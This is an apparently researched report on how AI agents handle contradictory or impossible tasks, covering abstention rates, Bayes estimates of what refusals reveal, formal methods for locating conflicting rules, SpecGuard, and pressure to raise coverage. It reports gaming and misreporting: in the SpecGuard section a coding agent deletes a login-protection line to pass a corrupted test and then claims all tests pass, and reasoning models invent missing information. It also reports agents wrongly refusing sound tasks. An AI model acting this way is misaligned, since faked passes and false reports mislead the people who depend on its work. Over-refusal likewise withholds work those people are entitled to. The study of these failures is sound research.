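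Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than versions without it. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. This may be because this kind of training rewards correct final answers and gives no credit for admitting that a question has none. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, abstained about equally well.

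Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer, but doubts in the text are still useful. An auditor with access to the reasoning could search it for mentions of a conflict, including on tasks the agent completed.

Later results on reasoning are mixed. Cheng and colleagues ran three Qwen3.5 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the two smaller models went ahead with impossible tasks less often, by 14.6 percentage points each. The largest went ahead more often, on 44.7% of impossible tasks compared with 40.0% without reasoning, because it tended to offer helpful alternatives when it should have stopped.

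Some of AbstentionBench's questions are defective. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that four models all answered when the benchmark's label required abstention, or all abstained from when it required an answer. The rate was highest, at 32.6%, in a set of moral dilemmas. No reply to these dilemmas could satisfy both the prompt and the label, because the prompt required an answer of A or B and ruled out opening with phrases such as "I cannot", while the label counted only an abstention as correct.

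A set of medical questions was almost as bad, at 32.5%. Most of the patient's history had been deleted to make questions unanswerable, but one was still answerable because it asked which operation removes the entire breast and listed mastectomy among the options.

Across the benchmark, all four models contradicted the label on 3,821 of 35,641 questions, or about 11%. Some of those labels may be right, because the four models were trained with the same method and may share mistakes. When Li and colleagues dropped the moral and medical sets, the scores of the five 14-billion-parameter models they compared rose by 3 to 9 points. The finding about reasoning probably still holds, because Kirichenko and colleagues also saw the decline on mathematics questions, and the audit found suspect labels for only 0.9% of GSM8K-Abstain, a set of school mathematics problems with information removed.

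The moral dilemmas were contradictory but produced few useful refusals. In one, a friend asks for help unloading a van full of stolen art. All four models chose the option of refusing to help, which counts as an answer rather than an abstention. The conflict was revealed because the models agreed with one another but not with the label.

### What one refusal is worth

Bayes's rule gives the probability that a refused task is contradictory. The calculation uses the share of all tasks that are contradictory, the rate at which the agent refuses contradictory tasks, and the rate at which it refuses sound ones. Liu and colleagues' results give rough estimates of the two refusal rates. The share of contradictory tasks varies from one workplace to another, so here we assume it is 5%.

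Out of 1,000 tasks, 50 are then contradictory and 950 are sound. The average agent refuses 41% of the contradictory tasks, or 20.5. If it also refuses 10% of the sound ones, that adds 95. Of the 115.5 refusals, 20.5 concern a contradictory task, which is about 18%. As a formula, with C for a contradictory task, S for a sound one and R for a refusal, this is

P(C | R) = P(C) · P(R | C) / [P(C) · P(R | C) + P(S) · P(R | S)]

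= (0.05 × 0.41) / (0.05 × 0.41 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.18.

Agents wrongly refused at most 10% of the sound versions. They carried out 90%, and the 10% they failed include any they refused, as well as any where they halted silently or left out a critical action. The rate of wrongful refusals may therefore be far lower than 10%, so the 18% is a minimum.

The agent doesn't refuse the other 59% of contradictory tasks, or 29.5 tasks. It also doesn't refuse at least 855 sound tasks, so when it doesn't refuse, the probability that the task is contradictory is at most 29.5/884.5, or 3.3%.

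| Sound tasks wrongly refused | Probability of a contradiction after a refusal | Probability without a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 30% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 52% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 68% | 3.0% |

A lack of refusal means about the same in every row, because the agent misses most contradictions. How much a refusal reveals depends heavily on how rarely the agent refuses sound tasks. A company can measure this by giving its agent tasks that people have already checked and carried out and counting the refusals.

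How much a refusal reveals also depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores imply that it carried out about 98% of the sound versions of these tasks and refused about 65% of the contradictory ones. If the probability of a contradiction again starts at 5%, a refusal from Gemini would raise it to at least about 60%. GPT-5.4's scores imply that it carried out about 80% of the sound versions and refused about 24% of the contradictory ones, so the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 6%. These estimates are based on just 32 pairs of tasks, so one or two different results would change them considerably.

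So far every task has been either contradictory or sound, but agents also refuse tasks with other flaws. Suppose another 5% of the company's tasks require a tool the agent doesn't have, and the agent refuses 67% of them. A thousand tasks would then produce 20.5 refusals of contradictory tasks, 33.5 of tasks with missing tools, and up to 90 of sound tasks. If all 90 occurred, only 14% of refusals would involve a contradiction, and a missing tool would be a likelier explanation than a contradiction. But an agent, unlike a classifier, can state its reason for refusing, so the company should read the refusals as well as count them.

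Asking other models helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because models tend to miss the same problems. If three agents made independent mistakes at the average rates, and all three refused a task, the probability of a contradiction would rise from 5% to at least 78%. But on 16 of the 263 pairs, at least 16 of the 17 models carried out the sound version and at most one refused the flawed version. Asking the same model again adds even less. GPT-5.5 attempted every task three times and got the same result each time on 84% of the flawed ones.

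The abstention rate across a whole log is an even weaker signal. If the average agent wrongly refused 10% of sound tasks, it would refuse 11.6% of all tasks when 5% were contradictory and 13.1% when 10% were. Harder inputs or a software update could easily cause the same increase. Even if every task were contradictory, the agent would refuse only 41% of them.

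## How can a suspected contradiction be confirmed and located?

A refusal can be evidence of a contradiction, but confirming one requires showing from the requirements themselves that no possible behaviour meets them all. The next step is to locate the contradiction by finding a smallest group of requirements that conflict. Both steps are routine when the requirements are in a formal language. They are harder in ordinary English, because somebody must first decide what the sentences mean.

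### Three rules that cannot all hold

Suppose the expense company gives an agent these rules:

- Rule A: decide every claim on the day it arrives.
- Rule B: ask a manager before deciding any claim over €500.
- Rule C: never contact a manager at a weekend.

A claim for €600 then arrives on a Saturday. Under rule A, the agent must decide it that day. Under rule B, it must ask a manager first, so it would have to ask on Saturday, which rule C forbids. This short argument is a complete proof, because it applies to every possible agent. But any two of the rules are compatible:

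| Rule dropped | What the agent can do with the claim |
|---|---|
| A | Ask a manager on Monday, then decide |
| B | Decide on Saturday without asking |
| C | Ask a manager on Saturday, then decide |

An auditor who compared the rules two at a time would therefore find nothing wrong. Bendík, Černá and Beneš (2017), in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, call a group like this a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Its members can't all hold, but removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. It is also commonly called a minimal unsatisfiable core.

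A simple way to find a core is a deletion filter. It removes one requirement and checks whether the others still conflict. If they do, it leaves that requirement out; otherwise, it puts it back. Once it has tried every requirement, whatever remains is a core.

The result can depend on the order in which the filter tests the rules. Suppose the company adds rule D, which requires the agent to hold every claim over €500 for two days while a fraud check runs. If the filter tries removing D first, it discards D, because A, B and C still conflict, and it ends with those three. If it tries removing B first, it discards B and then C, and ends with A and D, which conflict on any day of the week.

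Both results are correct, but a company that saw only the first might drop rule C and still have a contradiction. Dropping rule A would resolve both conflicts. Otherwise the company has to drop rule D and either B or C. Bendík and colleagues call each of these repairs a minimal correction set. They also point out that the number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of requirements, so their algorithm reports cores one at a time and the user can stop it at any time.

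### Infeasible linear programs

In linear programming, the requirements are linear equations and inequalities, and a core is called an irreducible infeasible subsystem. Suppose the Paris and Lyon offices must together spend at least €10,000 on travel, but Paris may spend at most €4,000 and Lyon at most €5,000. The two limits allow at most €9,000 in total, so the three requirements conflict, although any two of them are compatible. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used solver, explains that such a subsystem helps a user tell whether the data are wrong, the formulation is wrong or the problem really has no solution.

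An irreducible infeasible subsystem isn't necessarily the smallest one, as the two results for rules A to D illustrate. In *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti (2026) notes that finding the smallest is NP-hard even for linear programs, so no known method is fast on all of them. He cites a comparison on auction and scheduling problems in which the smallest subsystem took about 10,000 times as long to find as the one from a commercial solver, and was more than two constraints shorter in only 7% of cases. The solver's result should be good enough for most audits.

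Solvers also round numbers, which can produce a false conflict. In one of Fischetti's test problems, the official checker accepted a subsystem as infeasible, but exact arithmetic later showed that it had a solution.

### Counterstrategies

*Debugging Formal Specifications*, by Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, distinguishes two properties of rules for a system that keeps responding to inputs. The rules are satisfiable if at least one sequence of inputs and outputs obeys them. They are realisable only if the system has a valid response to every possible sequence of inputs, without knowing future inputs. Rules A, B and C are satisfiable, because an agent could obey all of them if no large claim ever arrived at a weekend. But they are not realisable, because the agent doesn't control when claims arrive.

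If the rules are unrealisable, the environment has a counterstrategy. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines this as a strategy that leads to a violation whatever the system does. For the expense agent, a €600 claim submitted on a Saturday is enough to force a violation. If the company can guarantee that no claims arrive at weekends, the counterstrategy disappears and the rules become realisable. Whether this task is contradictory therefore depends on what the agent may assume about its environment.

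Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give a numerical example. They study shields, which are components that override a trained controller when it is about to break a safety rule. On each turn, the environment picks a whole number x and the system replies with a whole number y, under two rules:

- If x < 2, then y > 1 on the next turn.
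- If x ≥ 2, then y < x on the same turn.

The environment plays x = 1 and then x = 2. On the second turn, y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, and no whole number is. If y could be a fraction, the system could play 1.5 on every turn without breaking a rule. The contradiction therefore depends on a third requirement, that y be a whole number, which is easy to overlook. Fischetti's method for linear programs includes such requirements among those the search may drop, so it can show when they contribute to a conflict.

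Könighofer and colleagues turn the counterstrategy into a game. The software plays the environment, and the engineer who wrote the rules plays the system and tries to obey them. The engineer always loses, but should learn why by playing. To keep the game short, the software first reduces the rules to a core.

Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, do this for a lift that serves three floors. The lift must start on the first floor, must not move up unless somebody has pressed a button, and must keep returning to the second floor. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can't obey all three rules. These rules form one of the specification's six cores. Only the rule against moving up without a request is in all six, so it is the only one that an engineer could repair on its own to make the whole specification realisable.

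### SpecGuard

All these methods start from formal requirements. Most instructions to AI agents are in English, so a program has to translate them first. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) automates this translation for programming tasks in which the description and the tests may conflict, like those in ImpossibleBench. The system checks a task before a coding agent starts work. In the paper's example of what can happen without such a check, an agent passed a corrupted test by deleting a line that protected users' login sessions, although the task had explicitly asked it to keep that line. The agent then reported that all tests passed.

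SpecGuard uses one language model in three roles:

1. The SpecAgent reads the description and the code, but not the tests. It writes a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The specification is a small program that calculates the intended output for each input.
2. The TestAgent translates the tests into Lean, without judging or repairing them.
3. The Certifier writes a connector, which passes each test's input to the specification and compares the result with the output that the test demands.

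The SpecAgent can't see the tests because it might copy an error from them into the specification. Lean then checks a theorem that every test case has been connected to the specification and that at least one fails. In the paper's notation, the aim is to prove that

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

or that no program f satisfies both formalisations.

One task asks for four-digit years, so year 1 should appear as "0001", but the corrupted test expects "001". The SpecAgent wrote a function that pads years with zeros to four digits. Lean computed the function's output for year 1 and checked that it differs from "001". This confirmed that any program that follows the specification must fail the test.

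If the comparison shows a conflict but the system can't complete the proof, SpecGuard reports the conflict without a certificate. It can also return "no conflict" or "inconclusive". A "no conflict" verdict doesn't prove that a working program exists.

Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks, after changing a test in each to contradict the description. They measured false positives on the original versions. For comparison, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol access to the code and tests, asked it to judge each task directly five times, and took the majority verdict.

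| Method and model | Conflicts detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Direct judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

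When both used the same model, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. But it wrongly cleared 39.8% of the conflicting tasks, compared with 8.1% for SpecGuard. The judge could have answered "inconclusive", but that was never its majority verdict.

The judge is therefore better for confirming a conflict, and SpecGuard is better for ruling one out. If 5% of a company's tasks were contradictory, then by Bayes's rule a conflict reported by the judge would have a 58% chance of being real, compared with 33% for one reported by SpecGuard. After a "no conflict" verdict, the chance that the task was contradictory anyway would be about 2% for the judge and 0.6% for SpecGuard. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a company that also held back every task SpecGuard found inconclusive would stop about 92% of the contradictory tasks, along with about 24% of the sound ones.

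SpecGuard did better when the TestAgent could see both the original test and the corrupted one. Claude Fable 5's detection rate rose to 89.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's certification rate rose to 67.0%. A company could sometimes provide both versions, for example when someone has just edited a test and the old version is still on file.

Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts that people had reported in Python projects on GitHub in 2026. SpecGuard, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a conflict in nine and certified eight of those. It found no conflict in one and was inconclusive on the other 12. The researchers searched for phrases such as "wrong assertion" and "incorrect test", and wrote each task description from recorded evidence of what the developers intended. Conflicts that nobody has noticed yet may be harder to prove, because there may be less evidence of what the developers want.

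### What the proof covers

A SpecGuard certificate is a proof about two pieces of Lean code. It doesn't show that the original task is contradictory unless the code means the same as the English description and the tests, and Lean can't check whether the meanings match.

The proof that rules A, B and C conflict has the same problem. It depends on reading "the day it arrives" as a calendar day. If the company meant a working day, a claim submitted on Saturday would count as arriving on Monday, and the agent could obey all three rules. The proof would still be valid, but it would apply to a rule the company never intended.

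*AgentRFC* (2026), which formalises the protocols that AI agents use to communicate, has categories for violations that are not confirmed defects in the protocol. When a checker finds a violation, the cause may be an assumption that the formalisation added, or source documents that don't settle what should happen.

An annotator with experience of Lean checked whether SpecGuard's translations were faithful in 60 certificates, 15 from each model. The annotator judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were faithful, while four of Kimi K3's and two of GPT-5.6 Sol's were spurious. Every certificate came from a task with a deliberate conflict, so the audit doesn't show how often SpecGuard certifies a conflict in a sound task.

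In one bad certificate, the description called for a chart to save normally, but the corrupted test required an error. The specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector marked the test as failed without checking what it required, as it would have done for any test. The verdict was correct and Lean accepted the proof, but the proof did not depend on what the test required.

Errors can also arise because a SpecGuard specification gives one output for each input, while a description may allow several. If a description asked for a list of names without specifying an order, a specification that sorted them alphabetically could conflict with a test that expected them by date. The task would not be contradictory, because a program could satisfy both the description and the test.

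Something similar may have affected the benchmark. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the corrupted test concerns behaviour that isn't in the description. By the strict definition, such a test doesn't contradict the description, and "inconclusive" is the right answer. SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol still certified conflicts in 32% of its runs on these tasks. The missing requirement must have entered the specifications from somewhere else, perhaps the existing code or the model's general knowledge.

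Connecting the two translations seems to be harder than writing them. Among 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% came from the connector, 20% from the specification and 8% from the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking. On 187 short programming problems with human-written reference specifications, SpecGuard's specifications were provably equivalent to the references in 96.3% of cases. Translation can therefore be very reliable when a problem is short and self-contained.

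Even a faithful certificate doesn't show whether the description or the test is wrong. SpecGuard assumes that the description is right and the test may be corrupted. If the developer had changed their mind and updated only the test, the certificate would be just as valid, but the description would need correcting.

### Stress-testing objectives written in prose

The documents that set out how chatbots should behave are much harder to formalise than a programming task. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that telling a model to "be helpful" and "be harmless" states a conflict between values but leaves the weight of each to be determined in training. These two instructions alone don't prove a contradiction, since many replies are both helpful and harmless. To confirm one, an auditor needs to find a specific request to which every possible reply breaks a rule.

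Zhang and colleagues searched for such requests in their stress test of OpenAI's published document. They started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, three language models wrote a request that made it hard to honour both values, and two more versions, each from a user who clearly favoured one value. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

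They then measured how much twelve models disagreed about each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies for each value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched every model's reply to a point on the scale. The disagreement score was

D = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. If two of five models scored 1 on a value and the other three scored 5, for example, the standard deviation would be 1.96. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A score that high requires at least two models to be three or more points apart.

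To link disagreement to the document, Zhang and colleagues gave the full text to three of the twelve models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had them judge whether replies from the five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, complied. They counted a request as a "frequent" violation if the majority of judges found a problem with all five replies. These violations made up 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Across narrower bands of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest to 9.7% in the highest.

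Disagreement is therefore useful for choosing which requests to examine first. But even in the highest band, about 90% of requests had at least one reply that passed. A failure by all five models doesn't prove a contradiction either, because a sixth reply might have complied. The judges could also call a reply "ambiguous", which counted as a problem, so vague wording alone could produce a "frequent violation".

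The judges' overall agreement was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of replies, while the other two judges each found problems with about 36%. If one judge's objection had been enough to count as a violation, the rate of frequent violations in the highest band would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%. The rise in that rate with disagreement is better evidence than any of the individual rates.

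### Contradiction, vagueness or different training?

Models can disagree about a request for several reasons, and the judges' verdicts help to tell these reasons apart. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern.

| Models' replies | Judges' verdicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | Agree that each reply breaks a rule | Contradiction |
| Differ | Split over the same reply | Vague wording |
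| Differ | Agree that some replies comply and others don't | Different training |
| Differ | Agree that all replies comply | The document leaves the choice open |
| Similar | Agree that all replies break a rule | Shared training, or a contradiction |

Zhang and colleagues found examples of most of these. On some risky requests, answering broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions". That is probably a contradiction, but an auditor would still have to rule out a partial answer that satisfied both the rule and the instruction.

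In another case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the resulting curriculum acceptable because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions broke the rule on factual accuracy. The models disagreed about what the rule required, so a clearer definition of factual accuracy might resolve the disagreement.

When somebody asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges accepted all the replies. The document may need more detail here, but nothing in it conflicts.

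The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the document says models should present views from across the range of opinion. A search for disagreement would miss this request because the models all responded the same way.

When models from several companies disagree, differences in training are hard to rule out as the cause. In the stress test, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's favoured efficiency. Comparing only OpenAI's models reduces this problem, because the company trains them to follow the same document. Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models was associated with 4.6 times the usual rate of frequent violations, compared with 3.3 times for disagreement among all twelve models, although the difference between these figures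 could be due to chance.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using judges from different companies, because models from the same family share biases and may agree even when the text is ambiguous. Its method traces each disagreement to a section of the document and drafts a correction for a person to approve. If the judges agree after the change, vague wording probably caused the disagreement.

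Some disagreement may not reflect stable preferences. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values and allowed them to answer "depends" or "equal preference". Individual models gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. If such a model has to choose, its choice may be close to arbitrary. This probably affected Zhang and colleagues' results less, because they let models respond freely, including with a refusal or a compromise.

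An auditor can also search the document directly for conflicting rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes VeriSpec, which extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's document and sorted them into 32 groups. The rules in each group had equal authority, so a conflict between them couldn't be settled by rank. A language model searched each group five times and found 13 possible inconsistencies, which cost about $56 in total. The researchers manually confirmed five, including some between rules in different sections, and reported them to OpenAI. They rejected the other eight, so a person still needs to check the wording when a model reports a conflict between rules written in prose.

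## How does pressure to answer more cases hide the warning?

Nobody will pay for a proof or a second round of labels unless they suspect a contradiction. At the expense company, the 1,000 declined claims are the reason to suspect one. But staff must decide each of those claims by hand, so a manager may want the number to fall. It will fall if the two offices settle their dispute, or if the company changes how the system answers or how it counts the answers, which is usually easier.

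### Six ways to raise coverage

Under Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2, the system answers the 9,000 routine claims, makes 180 errors and declines the 1,000 contested claims. The table shows what the company would report after each of six changes if it checked the answers against whatever labels it had kept. The offices follow opposite rules throughout.

| Change | Reported coverage | Reported error rate | Where the conflict still shows |
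|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2% | The refusals |
| Lower the threshold to 0.5 | 100% | 6.8% | The confidence scores and the error rate |
| Fix coverage at 95% | 95% | 4.5% | The threshold and the error rate |
| Remove the option to stop | 100% | 6.8% | The error rate |
| Train on forced answers | 100% | 1.8% | The offices' original decisions |
| Keep one office's labels | 100% | 2% | The deleted labels |
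| Count only completed claims | 100% | 2% | The claims without a decision |

Lowering the threshold does the least damage to the evidence, because the log still contains 1,000 claims with a confidence of 0.5 even though the refusals disappear. A coverage target fixes the abstention rate, so that rate is no longer evidence about the task. Similarly, the miss rate stops being evidence when adaptive conformal inference holds it at a target.

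Removing a classifier's option to stop has the same effect as setting its confidence threshold to zero. An agent may not record a confidence score, in which case its log contains only finished tasks. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 violated its specification far more often when it had no quick way to ask for human help.

Training on forced answers does more damage, because it removes the conflict from the data. A classifier that has to answer gives identical receipts the same answer. If the company stores those answers as labels and retrains on them, the contested claims now have consistent labels, so the new system predicts them almost perfectly, is confident about them and declines nothing. Its error rate is 1.8% against the stored labels (180 errors in 10,000 claims, all on routine ones), but it would still be 6.8% against the offices' own decisions.

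Deleting one office's labels has a similar effect. Suppose the company keeps only the first office's decisions on contested claims, and the system learns to predict them with probability 0.98. An audit of the remaining 9,500 labels finds about 190 errors, or 2%, at full coverage, which would be the best figures the company has ever had. But the system also applies the first office's rule to the second office's 500 contested claims. The second office would reverse about 490 of those decisions, which brings the total back to 680 errors.

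Finally, the company could leave the system unchanged but return the 1,000 declined claims to employees as "incomplete," exclude them from the total, and report that the system had decided 9,000 claims out of 9,000. An auditor could detect the omission by comparing the number of claims received with the number decided.

### The expense claims at 95% coverage

If the manager sets the target of 95%, the company's automation rate, which is the same as coverage, rises from 90% to 95%. Correct automatic decisions rise from 8,820 to 9,070, and the staff's workload halves. A report with only these figures would make the change look like a success, because it would omit the rise in errors from 180 to 430 and in selective risk from 2% to about 4.5%.

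Even a manager who saw the selective risk might find 4.5% acceptable. But it is an average, and 9,000 of the 9,500 answers behind it are the same as before. Let φ₁ and R₁ be the coverage and selective risk before the change, and φ₂ and R₂ the values after it. The error rate on the newly answered claims is

R_new = (φ₂R₂ − φ₁R₁) / (φ₂ − φ₁).

Here the error rate on the extra claims is (0.043 − 0.018)/0.05, or 50%, which is no better than a coin flip. The formula assumes that the mix of claims is unchanged and that the system gives the same answers to the claims it already answered. An auditor needs only two rows of a monthly report to use it, provided both include coverage and selective risk.

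### Scores that reward guessing

Benchmarks put similar pressure on developers of language models, since they usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, however uncertain the answer is, because an abstention always scores zero and a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero.

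"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which ImpossibleBench adapted. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair reply with invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t and that each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

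p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

if it answers, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. At t = 0.8, an error costs four points, which reverses the ranking of the expense company's options:

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 4 |
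|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,820 | 180 | 8,820 | 8,100 |
| 95% | 9,070 | 430 | 9,070 | 7,350 |
| 100% | 9,320 | 680 | 9,320 | 6,600 |

Kalai and colleagues want these targets in the established benchmarks because they doubt that a few extra tests for invented facts can outweigh the many scores that reward guessing. They also want the target stated in the question. If it isn't, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under a different penalty, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair.

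A penalty would not expose every conflict. A system that had learned only the first office's labels would be confident about the contested claims, and its answers would count as correct on a benchmark built from the same labels. Ordinary scoring also gives a model no reason to point out a contradiction, because a guess and a refusal both score zero when no answer can earn the point.

The same bias can enter through training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference from them. It adds that using one language model to grade another makes the problem worse. These arguments are about incentives and don't establish how much of a model's reluctance to abstain is due to its scores.

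### Multiple-choice questions with no right answer

*Wait, that’s not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this question by testing models on multiple-choice questions with two options, both wrong. In one example, the model was told to find the sum of 0 and 0 and respond only with A or B, but the options were 1 and 4. The task is misspecified because the options leave out the right answer. It is also contradictory if the reply must be both correct and one of the two letters. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the right answer anyway.

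The researchers compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that had further training to follow instructions or to produce replies that people prefer. On simple addition, with no hint that the options might be wrong, the pass rates were:

| Model | Base version | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 0% |
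| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% after instruction training, 100% after preference training |

In the three Qwen pairs, further training made the models much more likely to pick a wrong option. Worse arithmetic can't explain a change this large, because the trained version of Qwen2-Math-7B still chose the right option 89% of the time when there was one. Further training doesn't always have this effect. Instruction training made DeepSeekMath less likely to reject wrong options, but preference training more than reversed that. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B was better than the trained version at rejecting wrong options in arithmetic, but not on a set of general-knowledge questions.

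Some models could recognise the problem but rarely mentioned it unless the prompt raised the possibility. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 0.1% of the questions without a hint and 99% when the prompt warned that the answer might not be among the options. GPT-4o passed almost none with or without the warning, although it answered every question correctly when the right option was included. Results also depended on how the instruction was worded. Llama 3.1-405B passed 42.5% with the original instruction and about 80% on average across six versions of it. All these models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

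Góral and colleagues suspect that the habit comes partly from the people whose preferences train the models. They gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three with no right option. On average, people caught 2.02 of the three, and 14 caught none. The paper's conclusion that more than 80% struggled contradicts these figures. The other 36 people must have caught 101 of the 108 such questions they were given, so at most seven of them missed one or more. That means at most 21 of the 50 people (42%) missed any.

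In a sample of 50 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which records which of two replies a rater preferred, more than 40% of the preferred replies were wrong. When a rater has to choose between two bad replies, a model trained on that choice learns that one of them was good. Meta let its raters for Llama 3 write a better reply when neither was satisfactory, so they didn't have to endorse a bad reply, and there was a record that both options were bad.

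### The Therac-25's pauses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its stops are only an analogy for an AI system's refusals, but accident reports describe in detail how operators came to ignore the stops.

When the machine detected a minor problem, it paused, and the operator could press "P" to resume treatment up to five times before a full reset was required. According to *The Operator Interface*, many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 malfunctions for low dose rates. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

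*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs an accident at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons, then corrected it so quickly that one part of the software missed the change. As a result, the machine combined settings for two modes. The software apparently had no check for such a mismatch.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" as a low-priority pause. It showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units requested, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. But the first attempt had already burned him, and the second hit him as he was getting up to find help. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads; the prescribed dose was 180. He died five months later. In April, the same software fault gave another patient at the clinic a fatal overdose, and the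 machine then shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" again.

A software fault made the machine's settings inconsistent, but the prescription itself contained no contradiction. Pressing "P" did not cause the first burn. The comparison with AI systems is limited to the effect of frequent, unexplained stops that are easy to override. An expense clerk who sees 40 unexplained refusals a day and can clear each with one key will probably stop reading them.

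The Therac-20, a related machine, had the same software bug but also had independent hardware that kept the beam off. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, it blew fuses and tripped breakers about three times a week whenever new students used it. Leveson and Turner describe how the school's physicist, Frank Borger, investigated after hearing about the Tyler bug. He found that certain ways of editing the settings blew the fuses, and traced this to the same bug. The school had put up with these stops since it acquired the machine, even though they were evidence of the bug.

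### Staff targets at naviHealth

Pressure can also fall on the people who are supposed to disagree with a system. The company naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for American health insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, which has the same parent company. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. STAT's investigative series *Denied by AI* reported that naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Employees who did not follow the projections closely could lose their jobs.

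In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson denied that the algorithm is used to make coverage decisions and said its predictions "are estimates only".

This too is an analogy. The algorithm did not decline any cases, so the counterpart of a refusal is an employee's decision to depart from its projection. If employees often extended the stays of patients with dementia, for example, that would suggest the algorithm lacked some information about them. Under a 1% target, few such departures could appear in the data, however many patients needed more time. The algorithm's predictions would then look very accurate in a later comparison, because the staff had made the stays match them.

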